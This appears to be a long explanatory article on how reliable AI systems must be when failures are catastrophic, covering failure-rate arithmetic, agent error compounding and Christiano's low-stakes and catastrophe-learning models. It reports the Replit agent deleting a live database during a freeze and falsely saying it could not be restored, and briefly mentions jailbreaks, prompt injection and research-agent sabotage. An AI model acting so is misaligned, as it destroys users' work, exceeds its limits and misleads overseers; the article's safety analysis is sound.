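# How reliable an AI system must be when failures are catastrophic

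## What a failure rate is and why scale and stakes push it down

A reliability requirement for an artificial intelligence (AI) system limits how often, and how badly, the system may fail in a stated use. These limits are routine in older safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where a system often has to meet a numerical threshold before anyone may operate it. AI has no settled equivalent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI for policymakers, notes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that these systems will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. This hardly matters for many uses, such as film recommendations, where people can ignore a poor result, but it matters a great deal where one mistake can kill a person or do irreversible damage. In those uses, the tolerable rate may be one failure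 in a million decisions, or one in many billions. Most of these numbers follow from simple arithmetic and a few terms.

### Failure, exposure and severity

Computing engineers use "failure" more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. A system can fail even when it meets its specification, if the specification described the job badly. For example, a program that cuts a patient's notes to the requested length but drops a drug allergy has met its specification and still failed. The paper uses "error" for a wrong state inside the system, which may never affect the service. If a model misreads a digit and a later check catches the mistake, there was an error but no failure.

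For AI systems, the definition of failure also has to cover how the system reached its result. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) counts unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of software tools as failures, even when the final answer is correct. It counts declining to answer and passing the case to a person as a success when the system lacks support for an answer.

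The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per stated unit, such as a decision, a task, an hour or a mile. Without a unit, the percentage has no meaning. Suppose a manufacturer describes a system as "99.9% reliable", a failure rate of one in a thousand. If the unit is a year of operation, the system fails about once every thousand years. If it is an hour, a system that runs around the clock fails about nine times a year. If it is a decision, a system that makes a million decisions a day fails about a thousand times a day. Changing the unit can also alter how a figure sounds. A disk drive that averages 300,000 hours between failures has roughly a 3% chance of failing in a year of continuous use.

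A failure rate is the number of failures divided by *exposure*, which is the number of decisions, hours or miles over which a system can fail. People often don't record exposure for AI systems. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with 479 "disengagements", times when a self-driving test car left autonomous mode, from four companies testing on Californian roads between December 2017 and November 2019. The companies rank differently by raw count than by disengagements per mile, because a company that drives more has more chances to record one. For software agents, exposure might be hours of work or the number of tool calls.

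*Severity* is how much harm a failure does when it occurs. The usual measure of risk combines it with the failure rate:

risk ≈ probability of failure × average severity of a failure

On this measure, a thousand failures that cost $10 each count the same as a single failure that costs $10,000. The product can mislead when a few failures are vastly worse than the rest. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calculates safety this way but leaves the result out of its overall reliability score. Otherwise, an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% could have a respectable average score.

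Risk depends on how often a system fails and how much damage each failure does, so many operators reduce it by limiting the damage, even if the system fails just as often. The interviews in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) describe teams that let an agent read a live system but not change it, run its output through rule-based checks in an isolated copy of that system, or offer it only to their own employees, who can spot a mistake at once.

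### The arithmetic of scale

The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure. At one failure per million decisions, a system that makes a billion decisions will fail about 1,000 times. A service with ten million users who each ask it one question a day reaches a billion in 100 days.

Where one failure is already too many, the more useful quantity is the chance of having any at all. If a single decision fails with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. If the decisions are independent, *n* of them in a row all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

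1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* = 10⁻⁶ (one in a million) and *n* = 10⁶ (a million decisions), the expected number of failures is one, but the chance of at least one is 63%, because some runs of a million decisions contain no failures and others contain two or more. When *np* is small, the chance of at least one failure is very nearly *np*. Keeping that chance below 1% over a billion decisions therefore requires *p* to be below about 10⁻¹¹, or one failure in a hundred billion decisions.

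| Failure rate per decision | Expected failures in a million decisions | Chance of at least one | Expected failures in a billion decisions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 1,000 | nearly 100% | 1,000,000 | nearly 100% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 63% | 1,000 | nearly 100% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 | 63% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.01 | 1% |

If a system is used ten times as much, its failure rate must be ten times lower to keep the overall chance of a failure the same. A system can therefore meet its requirement in a small pilot but miss it after a successful launch, even if its code hasn't changed.

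### Tasks with many steps

Exposure also builds up within a single task. An AI agent, a system that carries out a job through a series of actions, may take dozens or hundreds of steps. If all *N* steps of a task must be right, and each independently succeeds with probability *p*, the task succeeds with probability *p*ᴺ. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that a model that gets 99% of its steps right completes 90.4% of ten-step tasks, about 37% of hundred-step tasks and 0.004% of thousand-step tasks. Its chance of success drops below one half at 69 steps.

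The same formula also shows that a small improvement in reliability per step can greatly increase the length of task a system can complete, as *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) stresses. The longest task that a system completes half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is about 69 when *p* is 99% and about 693 when *p* is 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point therefore makes that task ten times as long.

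The formula describes real agents only roughly, because it assumes that every step carries the same risk and that errors are independent. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long tasks to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered once they had gone wrong. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model completed 75.8% of short tasks. If its errors were independent, it would have completed about 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed 22.2%. Across the ten models in that experiment, the average fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, but was 52.1% on very long ones, where steady compounding would have made it much lower.

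Recovery partly explains such departures. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models an agent that can be in a clean state, a contaminated state (it has made an error but can still fix it) or a state of irreversible failure. Whether the agent survives a long run depends mainly on how often it detects an error and returns to the clean state. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of the field, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline, not an established law, and adds that tasks tend either to go well or to go badly off course. Raising the success rate on short tasks to the hundredth power therefore gives only a first estimate of the success rate on a task a hundred times as long, and that estimate could be too high or too low.

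### Why high stakes lower the tolerable rate

Some harm, such as a death, cannot be undone. An online shop that prices a book wrongly, by contrast, can refund the customer, correct the price and look for the cause, which helps to prevent the next failure. Paul Christiano (2016), in *Learning with Catastrophes*, calls an event a catastrophe if it is so bad that it must not happen even once. Whether harm can be undone often depends as much on the circumstances as on the act. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI agent that made a purchase without its user's permission and another that deleted a company's production database against instructions. A shop can usually refund a purchase, but a deleted database can be restored only if somebody kept a copy. The more an agent acts on its own, the fewer chances people have to stop an error before it does harm.

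The more people a system serves, the more harm a given failure rate causes. A doctor with a dangerous misconception can harm only their own patients, but a program with the same misconception may advise patients in every hospital that uses it. A failure rate that would be excellent over one doctor's career can mean regular deaths across a national health service.

Copies of one model also share the same errors. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each run a diagnostic program that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one hospital a day has a failure, and the others can help it. If the programs are all copies of one model and whatever defeats one defeats all, every hospital fails on the same day about once in three years, and none fails in between. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so an operator who looks only at the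 rate per hospital will miss the difference, even though the shared failure may be far harder to survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a small number of models now underpin applications in healthcare, finance and education, and that even separately developed models may process information in similar ways and share weaknesses. It also says that evidence of correlated failures in deployed multi-agent systems remains limited, so it is unclear how closely real systems resemble the second case.

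Attackers change the calculation again, because they search for the rare inputs that make a system fail. An input that turns up by chance once in a billion requests is a negligible risk until an attacker finds it and can send it every time. Finding one sometimes takes little skill. According to the same report, researchers got past the safety training of language models by rewording harmful requests in the past tense. An attacker may not even need to address the system directly. In a *prompt injection*, someone hides instructions in a web page or database, and an agent that reads them may follow them against its user's wishes.

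### Average case, worst case and distribution shift

*Average-case performance* is how well a system does on average across typical inputs. *Worst-case performance* is how badly it can do on any input it might meet. A score on a standard test set measures the average case, which may be enough when mistakes do little harm. But systems with the same average can fail in very different ways. Suppose two image-recognition programs are both right 99.9% of the time. One makes scattered, harmless mistakes. The other is wrong about every overturned lorry, and overturned lorries make up one in a thousand of the test pictures. Only the first is suitable for a self-driving car, even though their scores are equal.

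A failure rate is an average over some mix of inputs, and it holds for that mix. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in a system's training or testing and the inputs it meets in use. Some image classifiers, for example, are known to misclassify objects when the lighting or background changes. If engineers test a car's camera system on photographs from sunny afternoons and measure one failure per million pictures, that rate may be accurate for sunny afternoons, but the same system might fail on one picture in a hundred at dusk in the rain. Pan and colleagues therefore argue that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, supporting evidence, and an "operational envelope", a description of the users, inputs and conditions to which the claim applies.

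A worst-case guarantee would remove much of this dependence because it would hold for every input within its scope, whether common or rare, accidental or malicious. But it is much harder to obtain, because there are far too many possible inputs to check one by one.

### Capability is a different property

A system's capability is what it can do at all, and its reliability is whether it will do it each time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a highly capable system can be unreliable and that a less capable one can be very reliable within its limits. They evaluated 15 models and found that two years of rapid gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. Some agents could solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next under the same conditions.

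Two agents can have the same 90% success rate but differ in how much an operator can rely on them. One always completes the same 90% of the tasks in its job and always fails the other 10%. The other has a 90% chance of completing any task on each attempt. The first agent's operator can learn which tasks to give to a person and lose very little. The second agent's operator cannot sort tasks this way, and can expect five attempts in a row at the same task to all succeed only 59% of the time. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent like the second may still be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but be unacceptable as a system that acts alone.

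More capable systems tend to fail less often on any fixed set of tasks, and at the limit the distinction between capability and reliability disappears, since a system that never makes a mistake is perfectly reliable. But an improvement from 90% to 99%, which would count as a great advance on most tests, lowers the failure rate only from one in ten to one in a hundred. A requirement of one in a million is still 10,000 times lower.

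## Deciding whether any single failure can be absorbed

A failure rate of one in a million is hard to reach and to demonstrate, so an assessor should first find out whether the intended use requires one. Good average-case performance is enough if no single decision can do much harm and people can correct the system before the harm adds up, but not if one bad decision can do irreversible damage. Christiano made this distinction in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021), a post about training AI systems to act as people intend.

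### What makes a setting low-stakes

In Christiano's informal definition, a situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour then matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. In a high-stakes situation, one or a few decisions can do catastrophic harm. The definition also covers what AI systems can do to the people and machinery that correct them. If a system could quickly corrupt its own training or take control of resources, a few of its decisions would matter a great deal, even if its ordinary work were harmless.

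Christiano wanted to separate two problems that developers usually face together, which are finding an objective that rewards the right behaviour and keeping the model behaving well when its inputs change. He argues that low stakes largely remove the second problem. Suppose a company trains a filter for junk email, and advertisers then invent a new kind of message. The filter lets these messages through for a week, until the company labels some of them and retrains it. That week of poor filtering is the only harm from the distribution shift, and nobody had to foresee the new messages. If the system controls a car's brakes instead, its first bad decision after a shift may kill someone, and retraining can't undo that.

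### The formal definition

The formal version concerns a system that makes *T* decisions in a row. It compares the system with an aligned model, meaning one of similar ability that acts as its operators intend. Three quantities matter:

- *U*[*t*](*y*) is the total value people can expect if the system gives output *y* at step *t* and behaves like the aligned model at every later step.
- ρ (rho) is the largest difference in *U*[*t*] that the choice of a single output can make.
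- *k* is the delay before retraining takes effect, counted in decisions. Developers can train the model on everything up to step *t* before it makes decision *t* + *k*.

The low-stakes goal is for the system's total loss, compared with the aligned model, to stay within

O(ρ*k*√*T*)

The O means "up to a constant factor". Because the bound grows with the square root of *T*, four times as many decisions double the permitted loss, so the average permitted loss per decision halves. If the system runs long enough, with ρ and *k* fixed, the loss becomes a negligible share of the total value.

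The argument that retraining can achieve this borrows from online learning, the study of systems that learn while they make decisions. Its central quantity is regret. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) defines regret as the learner's total loss minus the loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Christiano compares the learner with the aligned model instead. Let *y*[*t*] be the system's output at step *t* and *y**[*t*] the output of the aligned model. If the steps run from 0 to *T*, the regret is

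*U*[0](*y**[0]) − *U*[*T*](*y*[*T*])

The left-hand term is the value of acting well from the start, and the right-hand term is the value people actually get. (Christiano's post has these two terms the wrong way round.) Two neighbouring steps are linked by an equation:

*U*[*t* + 1](*y**[*t* + 1]) = *U*[*t*](*y*[*t*])

Both sides describe the same course of events, in which the system makes its own decisions up to step *t* and aligned ones afterwards. Now take the loss at each step, *U*[*t*](*y**[*t*]) − *U*[*t*](*y*[*t*]), and add these losses up:

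(*U*[0](*y**[0]) − *U*[0](*y*[0])) + (*U*[1](*y**[1]) − *U*[1](*y*[1])) + … + (*U*[*T*](*y**[*T*]) − *U*[*T*](*y*[*T*]))

The last term in each bracket cancels the first term of the next, leaving only the regret. For example, if there are three decisions, each worth 1, the aligned model would earn 3. The real system gets the full value of the first decision, none of the second and half of the third, so it earns 1.5. Its one-step losses are 0, 1 and 0.5, which add up to the regret of 1.5.

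The sum breaks a question about the whole future into questions about single decisions, which developers can train a model on. They usually use stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model slightly after each example, or small batch of examples, to reduce its loss.

### Where the proof stops

The argument so far needs no assumption about the shape of the loss, but the √*T* bound requires the loss to be *convex*, or shaped like a bowl, so that a learner that keeps moving downhill approaches the lowest point. For convex losses, *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* gives online gradient descent a regret bound that grows with √*T*. Neural networks have losses with many dips and ridges, and Christiano accepts that nobody can easily prove the same bound for them.

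He expects something similar to hold anyway. If training cannot find the best possible network, that handicap affects aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and he thinks that explanation would supply most of what is needed to establish the bound. He also considered the experiments he knew of broadly consistent with the theory, and said he would revise his view if new ones were not. These are reasons to expect the bound to hold, but they don't guarantee it. One reader of the post objected that low regret against the best model training can find is not very reassuring if human experts would do the job better than any such model.

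The treatment of delay, by contrast, looks pessimistic. For convex losses and a fixed delay, the textbook *Online Learning* (2019) gives a regret that grows with √(*kT*), which is smaller than *k*√*T*. *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) traces one method for getting this result back to work from 2002. The method replaces one learner with *k* learners that take turns, so each gets its feedback before its next decision. Each learner makes *T*/*k* decisions and has a regret of about √(*T*/*k*), so the total is about √(*kT*).

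### What the bound allows

Suppose each decision is worth 1 and the hidden constant is 1. A system that makes a million decisions, with ρ = 1 and *k* = 10, may lose at most 10 × √1,000,000 = 10,000, or 1% of the total value. The other rows of the table change one or more of these figures.

| Largest loss from one decision (ρ) | Delay in decisions (*k*) | Number of decisions (*T*) | Bound on total loss | Share of total value |
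|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10⁶ | 10⁴ | 1% |
| 1 | 10 | 10⁸ | 10⁵ | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 100% |
| 100 | 10 | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 100% |
| 10⁶ | 10 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 times the total |

If one decision can destroy everything, the bound permits a loss 10,000 times the total value, so it offers no assurance. It already offers none once a single decision can do as much damage as 100 ordinary ones. The system might still do no harm, but this argument gives no reason to expect that. The sharper √(*kT*) bound would cut the permitted loss in the third row to about 3% of the total value, but it would still offer no assurance in the last row. A longer run wouldn't help either, because the average loss shrinks over time only if ρ stays fixed, and a decision that can end the whole enterprise puts more value at risk the longer the enterprise would have lasted.

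A regret bound also doesn't protect any particular stretch of decisions. A forum discussion, *"Max out the regret during training" is extremely infeasible*, acknowledges that a system that satisfies such a bound could still give a bad result 1,000 times in a row. This is tolerable for a junk email filter. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most learning algorithms with such guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable. These algorithms maximise the sum of the payoffs from each round. Where a catastrophe is possible, the paper treats each payoff as the chance of getting through that round safely, so the relevant quantity is the product of the payoffs. The sum can stay close to its maximum while the product falls towards zero, as the success rate does on a task with many steps.

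There is another gap, because Christiano's argument assumes a perfect objective. Real developers have to rely on human judges, automated scores or both, and these make mistakes. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, build on his definition to outline how a company might argue that an AI research agent is safe to use internally. They allow for an objective that leaves the model wrong in a fraction ε′ of cases, and the bound becomes

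O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*)

The added term grows in proportion to *T*, so its share of the total value doesn't shrink as the system runs longer. With ρ = 1, *k* = 10 and ε′ = 1%, the bound is 2% of the total value after a million decisions and 1.1% after a hundred million, and it never falls below 1%. Retraining corrects only the mistakes that the objective penalises.

### Three questions for an assessor

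Few organisations can calculate ρ or *k* exactly, but they can ask about the factors that determine them: whether anyone can undo the harm, how soon someone will notice it, and how many copies will act before a correction reaches them.

Whether anyone can undo the harm largely determines ρ. The answer should cover the worst output the system could give, even if it has never given it, and the worst situation that earlier decisions could create. Suppose an agent deletes a company's old backups one day and its live database a month later. Deleting the backups does little harm if the agent behaves well from then on. But if it deletes the database when no backup remains, the company loses the data permanently, so ρ is large, even though the same command would have been a nuisance while the backups existed.

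The delay includes the time it takes to notice a failure. Christiano's *k* covers retraining, but developers cannot retrain on a failure nobody has seen. He recognises that evidence about whether a decision was right may take years to arrive. An assessor should therefore add up the time to discover the problem, collect data, retrain the model and install the new version. Some harm is never discovered. If a hiring program wrongly rejects good applicants, the employer may never find out how well they would have done.

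The more copies of a system are running, the more decisions it makes before a failure can be corrected. If 1,000 copies each make 50 decisions an hour and a correction takes two days, the system makes 2.4 million decisions before the correction is in place. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an effective process for updating every copy. A small trial may be low-stakes even when the full service is not, which is one reason to release a system in stages.

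Some systems could cause a disaster only by taking several bad actions. Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions an agent would need to sabotage a piece of research, then compare this with the number its error rate allows before the next reset. For instance, an agent that takes 1,000 actions between resets with a 1% error rate will make about ten bad ones. That is reassuring if sabotage takes 100 bad actions, but not if it takes five. The comparison depends on the resets working and on separate runs being unable to coordinate. It can also go out of date, since further training may enable the agent to do the same damage in fewer actions.

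### A summariser, a database agent and a dosing system

A program that summarises news articles for office workers is usually low-stakes, because readers can check the original article and one misleading summary rarely causes lasting harm. Errors can still go unnoticed, since a reader who sees only the summary can spot a strange claim more easily than an omission. If a hospital uses the same program to summarise patients' notes, omitting a drug allergy could kill someone. The stakes depend on what people do with the output, so the assessor has to judge each use separately.

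When an agent can write to a database, a single failure may or may not be recoverable. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing Replit's coding agent. Fortune (2025), drawing on his posts, reported that the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes. The agent then claimed that he could not restore the data. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), Lemkin found that the rollback function worked after all. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, had listed database changes among the changes a rollback reverses.

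Lemkin noticed the deletion quickly and somebody had kept the data, so the business could absorb the failure. But this depended on a recovery function whose existence he had come to doubt. An operator who wants to count a deletion as reversible should test this by restoring a copy before the agent starts work, rather than rely on the agent's account of what is possible. The freeze didn't protect the data either, because it was only an instruction, which the agent could ignore. The Register reports Lemkin's complaint that the service had no way to enforce a freeze. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent could only plan. The first two changes lower ρ without making the model more reliable.

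Drug dosing is high-stakes for most drugs. A doctor can sometimes correct a slightly wrong dose at the next visit, but a large overdose may kill within hours, and retraining the model afterwards doesn't help that patient. Slower damage, such as kidney injury, may go unnoticed for months while every hospital using the same model repeats the error. A hard limit on the dose a pump can deliver would reduce ρ, but patients' lives would then depend on that limit.

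A dosing system also can't learn by trying doses to see what happens. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees Without Sacrificing Effectiveness* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and Russell, 2025) gives the example of an agent with two untried actions. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent has no way to tell which is which, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result by trial and error. The paper's remedy is to let the agent ask a mentor, such as a supervising doctor. However, Plaut and colleagues showed in 2024 that an agent that rarely asks is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe. Under stricter conditions, the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of questions both fall towards zero. One condition is that an action that is safe in one case is probably safe in similar cases. Two patients may have almost identical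 records except for an allergy, so the system's measure of similarity would have to treat that difference as large. Even then, the system is guaranteed to be only about as safe as the doctor.

For uses in which one failure is already too many, Christiano has a separate model, his 2016 account of learning with catastrophes.

### Harm in many small steps

Even when each decision is low-stakes, the total harm can be large. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. He warns that AI could still do enormous damage there if people cannot understand what it is doing, because things could get worse through a thousand small changes that nobody understood well enough to object to. For example, a news summariser that slightly favours one political party might never produce a summary worth complaining about, yet over several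 years it could shift the opinions of millions of readers. Retraining would not help if the people who rate the summaries also missed the slant.

This harm belongs to the term that grows in proportion to *T* in Buhl and colleagues' formula. They discuss a version in which a research agent makes statements that are misleading but not technically false, each too minor for a reviewer to catch. They reset the agent between runs to make coordination harder, but concede that other methods may be needed to catch individually harmless errors that add up to harm. An assessor who has called a use low-stakes therefore still needs some check on its long-term effects, preferably one that doesn't rely on the judgements used in training.

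How serious this objection is depends on how well developers can already train models in low-stakes settings. A later commenter on Christiano's post argues that existing techniques are good enough to "declare victory" there, but expects no formal proof. Some researchers have become similarly optimistic. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had recently left a job in AI safety, as saying that "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He reasons that developers can learn from their mistakes because AI improves gradually and no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He is applying the low-stakes argument to AI development as a whole, and it fails if one of those mistakes is irreversible.

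The same article quotes Jan Leike, head of alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, saying that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger and Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also expect the hard part to be overseeing systems more capable than their overseers. Developers often train a separate model to predict how people would score an output, then train the system to score well. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* shows mathematically that such a model can make few errors on its test data and still lead to a system with large regret, mainly because optimising for the scores changes the outputs that the model has to judge. A low enough error does guarantee low regret, but a developer would need to know how low that is. Buhl and colleagues, who worked through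 a low-stakes case in detail, concluded that their argument "is not strong with current techniques".

The optimistic view is therefore most convincing for work that people can check, such as summaries of short articles, and least convincing for work they cannot judge. The commenter also observes that accounts of AI risk now rely more on sudden, irreversible change than they used to, which the low-stakes setting rules out by definition.

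## Christiano's model of learning with catastrophes

When a single bad decision would be catastrophic, retraining the system afterwards is too late, so developers have to find and remove the bad decision before the system makes it in the real world. Christiano's 2016 post describes conditions under which they could do this in principle. His example of a catastrophe is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. He notes that machine learning usually cannot reliably avoid such events without strong statistical assumptions, such as that the streets a car meets in use will resemble those in its training data. His model replaces most of these assumptions with a judge who can recognise a catastrophe in a simulation.

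### Episodes, transcripts and the oracle

An agent interacts with its environment in a series of *episodes*. For the car, an episode might be one journey. Each episode produces a *transcript*, the full record of what the agent observed and did, and a reward between 0 and 1. The model also covers simple classification, where the transcript is a single input and its label.

During training, the developers can consult a *catastrophe oracle*, which decides whether a transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a person, such as a quality-assurance analyst. The oracle can judge any sequence of observations and actions, including one that never happened, so developers can simulate a crash, have the oracle judge it, and train the car on the result before it ever drives on a road.

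The oracle should call a transcript catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible, meaning that people have a right to expect the agent to handle them. A car that speeds up towards a pedestrian in plain view meets both conditions. If the car brakes as hard as it can and still hits someone who has fallen from a bridge, it hasn't made a bad decision. If it drives badly after a simulator turns the road into water, the observations weren't plausible.

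The agent can't consult the oracle during a real episode, because nobody has time to review, for example, each turn of a car's steering wheel. If a real episode produces a catastrophic transcript, the learning algorithm has failed, however much reward it earned earlier. Christiano therefore measures performance by both the probability of catastrophic failure and the total reward if no catastrophe occurs.

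He also relaxes the usual standard for reward, which compares a learner with the best *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) in some class. Christiano instead compares the learner with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, so a careful car is not penalized for arriving later than a reckless one.

The setting described so far is the online version, in which the agent keeps learning from real episodes and any of them can end the attempt. In the batch version, the learner first receives a large number of training episodes. Catastrophes during training carry no penalty, and only the reward and the probability of catastrophe at test time count. This is closer to the situation of a company that finishes training a model before releasing it.

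### The hardening loop

With unlimited access to the oracle, a simple procedure would be enough. Christiano calls it "hardening" the learner. Before each real episode, the developers do the following:

1. Run the agent in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
2. If the oracle finds a catastrophic one, add it to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and return to step 1.
3. If it finds none, begin the real episode.

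A reward of −1 is lower than any ordinary episode can earn. Suppose the search finds a simulated street where the low sun makes the car accelerate towards a child. The developers train the car on that transcript and then repeat the whole search, because the training might have made the car dangerous on a street where it used to be safe.

The loop ends because a competent learner can make only a limited number of these mistakes. Suppose the learner chooses among 1,000 policies, at least one of which is never catastrophic, and discards a policy as soon as it produces a catastrophe. Each return to step 1 removes one policy, and a safe policy always remains, so the search must stop finding catastrophes after at most 999 corrections. Christiano claims more generally that the number of corrections is at most the time the learner needs to find the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of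 episodes. This depends on the learner's competence, because a learner that forgot old lessons as it learned new ones could repeat the loop forever.

Once the search finds no catastrophes, the next episode is safe as long as the oracle makes no mistakes and the agent behaves as it did in the search. If the agent chooses some actions at random, the developers would have to run it many times in each environment. They don't need to know which environments are common. Distribution shift isn't a threat either, because the search has already covered every environment the agent will encounter.

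The search quickly becomes too large to run. If each observation is a single yes or no, *n* observations can come in 2ⁿ sequences, and the agent might go wrong on any of them. A computer that tests a billion sequences a second would need 13 days for 50 observations and about 40 trillion years for 100. A car's camera produces far more than 100 bits in a single picture. The loop proves that the problem has a solution, but Christiano describes designing a practical algorithm as an open problem.

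### A game against an adversary

Christiano replaces the full search with a second learner, the adversary, which plays the part of the environment. The adversary supplies observations, the agent responds with actions, and the adversary wins if the oracle labels the resulting transcript catastrophic. Before each real episode, the agent must get through *N* games in a row without a catastrophe, where the developers choose *N*. When the adversary wins, the transcript is added to the agent's training data with a reward of −1 and to the adversary's with +1, and the count returns to zero. When the adversary loses, the transcript is added to the adversary's data with −1, and the count rises by one.

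This is a form of adversarial training, and it gives up the guarantee. An adversary with a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning each game would lose 1,000 games in a row 37% of the time. Even a very long run of losses is evidence only about that adversary. Christiano hopes that if a good enough adversary can't produce a catastrophe, the real environment can't either. But he sees serious problems with the approach and doubts it can work on its own. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) later tried adversarial training on a language model that continues stories.

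A forum post that sets out an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor, *Online Learning 2: Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, calculates how much a good guess about the location of the danger could save. In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees how well it does. Here the learner first explores *K* options in conditions where catastrophes are harmless, such as a simulation, and then settles on one for real use. It should be within ε of the best option with probability 1 − δ. Ordinary rewards are at most *b*, and a catastrophe costs 1/τ, where τ is the tolerable risk. A standard algorithm needs a number of trials proportional to

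*K*(*b* + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε²

If *b* = 1 and τ is one in a million, the squared bracket is about 10¹². The learner needs so many trials because most contain no catastrophe, yet a single catastrophe would completely change an option's average.

The post's alternative is to sample from a guess about which inputs cause catastrophes, and to cap the penalty. The guess can be wrong, but it must give each dangerous input at least 1/*a* of its true share of the danger. The number of trials is then proportional to

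*K*(*b* + *a*(ε + *b*))² ln(1/δ)/ε²

With *a* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the squared bracket is 144, so the learner needs about seven billion times fewer trials. A commenter thought that a simpler method, repeatedly sampling the suspected dangers to check that an option is safe, would lead to much the same conclusion.

The saving depends on conditions that the post calls "very tricky to meet". The guess must contain some truth about every option, at least one option must carry no risk, and the learner must know how often each input occurs in real use. Exploration must also be harmless, which it would not be if the system could escape from its simulation. The sequel, *Online Learning 3: Adversarial Bandit Learning with Catastrophes*, criticises the fixed set of examples and the sharp separation between exploration and use as too simple. It also identifies the underlying difficulty that the regret of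 standard online learners often grows with the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs. Christiano's low-stakes bound has the same weakness because it grows with ρ.

### Why "not even once" still needs a number

Christiano measures performance as a probability, although "not even once" sounds like a requirement of zero. Only the full search could bring that probability to zero. Any method that developers can actually run leaves some chance of failure, so somebody has to decide how small that chance must be.

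The second measure, reward, makes it harder to avoid deciding how much risk to accept, because a car that never leaves the garage has no crashes but also earns no reward. Suppose one car has a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per journey and earns a reward of 0.6, while another has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance and earns 0.9. The model doesn't determine which is better. An assessor who sets a limit of one in 500 million can reject the second car, while an assessor who sets it at one in 50 million can accept both and choose the second for its higher reward.

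The limit also has to cover a stated period, because the chance of surviving a run of steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a paper on agents that run without resets, uses this product to argue that such agents inevitably end in an irreversible state if they cannot completely avoid hazards. This is true if the risk at each step stays above some fixed positive level, but not if the risk falls fast enough. If the risk at each step *k* is 1/*k*² from the second step onwards, the agent's chance of surviving never drops below one half. If the risk is 1/*k* instead, the chance of surviving *n* steps is 1/*n*, which approaches zero. An operator who wants to run a system indefinitely therefore needs evidence of how quickly its risk is falling, as well as evidence that it is low today.

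### Whether any policy is always safe

The model assumes that at least one policy never produces a catastrophic transcript, whatever the environment does. One reader of Christiano's post objected that this is a strong assumption. If the environment can do anything a computer could simulate, and the oracle looks only at outcomes, then for any outcome the oracle would label catastrophic, some environment produces it no matter what the agent does. In one such environment, a pedestrian falls in front of the car on every journey, however carefully it drives. Every search would then find another crash, so the hardening loop would never finish.

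Developers could respond by limiting the environments they consider, for example by assuming that pedestrians never exceed a certain speed and that the brakes always work. Any guarantee then holds only under those assumptions, and someone has to show that real driving conditions satisfy them.

Alternatively, the oracle could judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome, as Christiano's conditions for the label already require. A safe policy is then much more likely to exist, since a car can always brake, even when braking doesn't prevent the crash. But the reader suspected that such an oracle would in practice judge whether the agent could have known its actions would cause something bad. The guarantee would then cover only the catastrophes that the agent could have foreseen.

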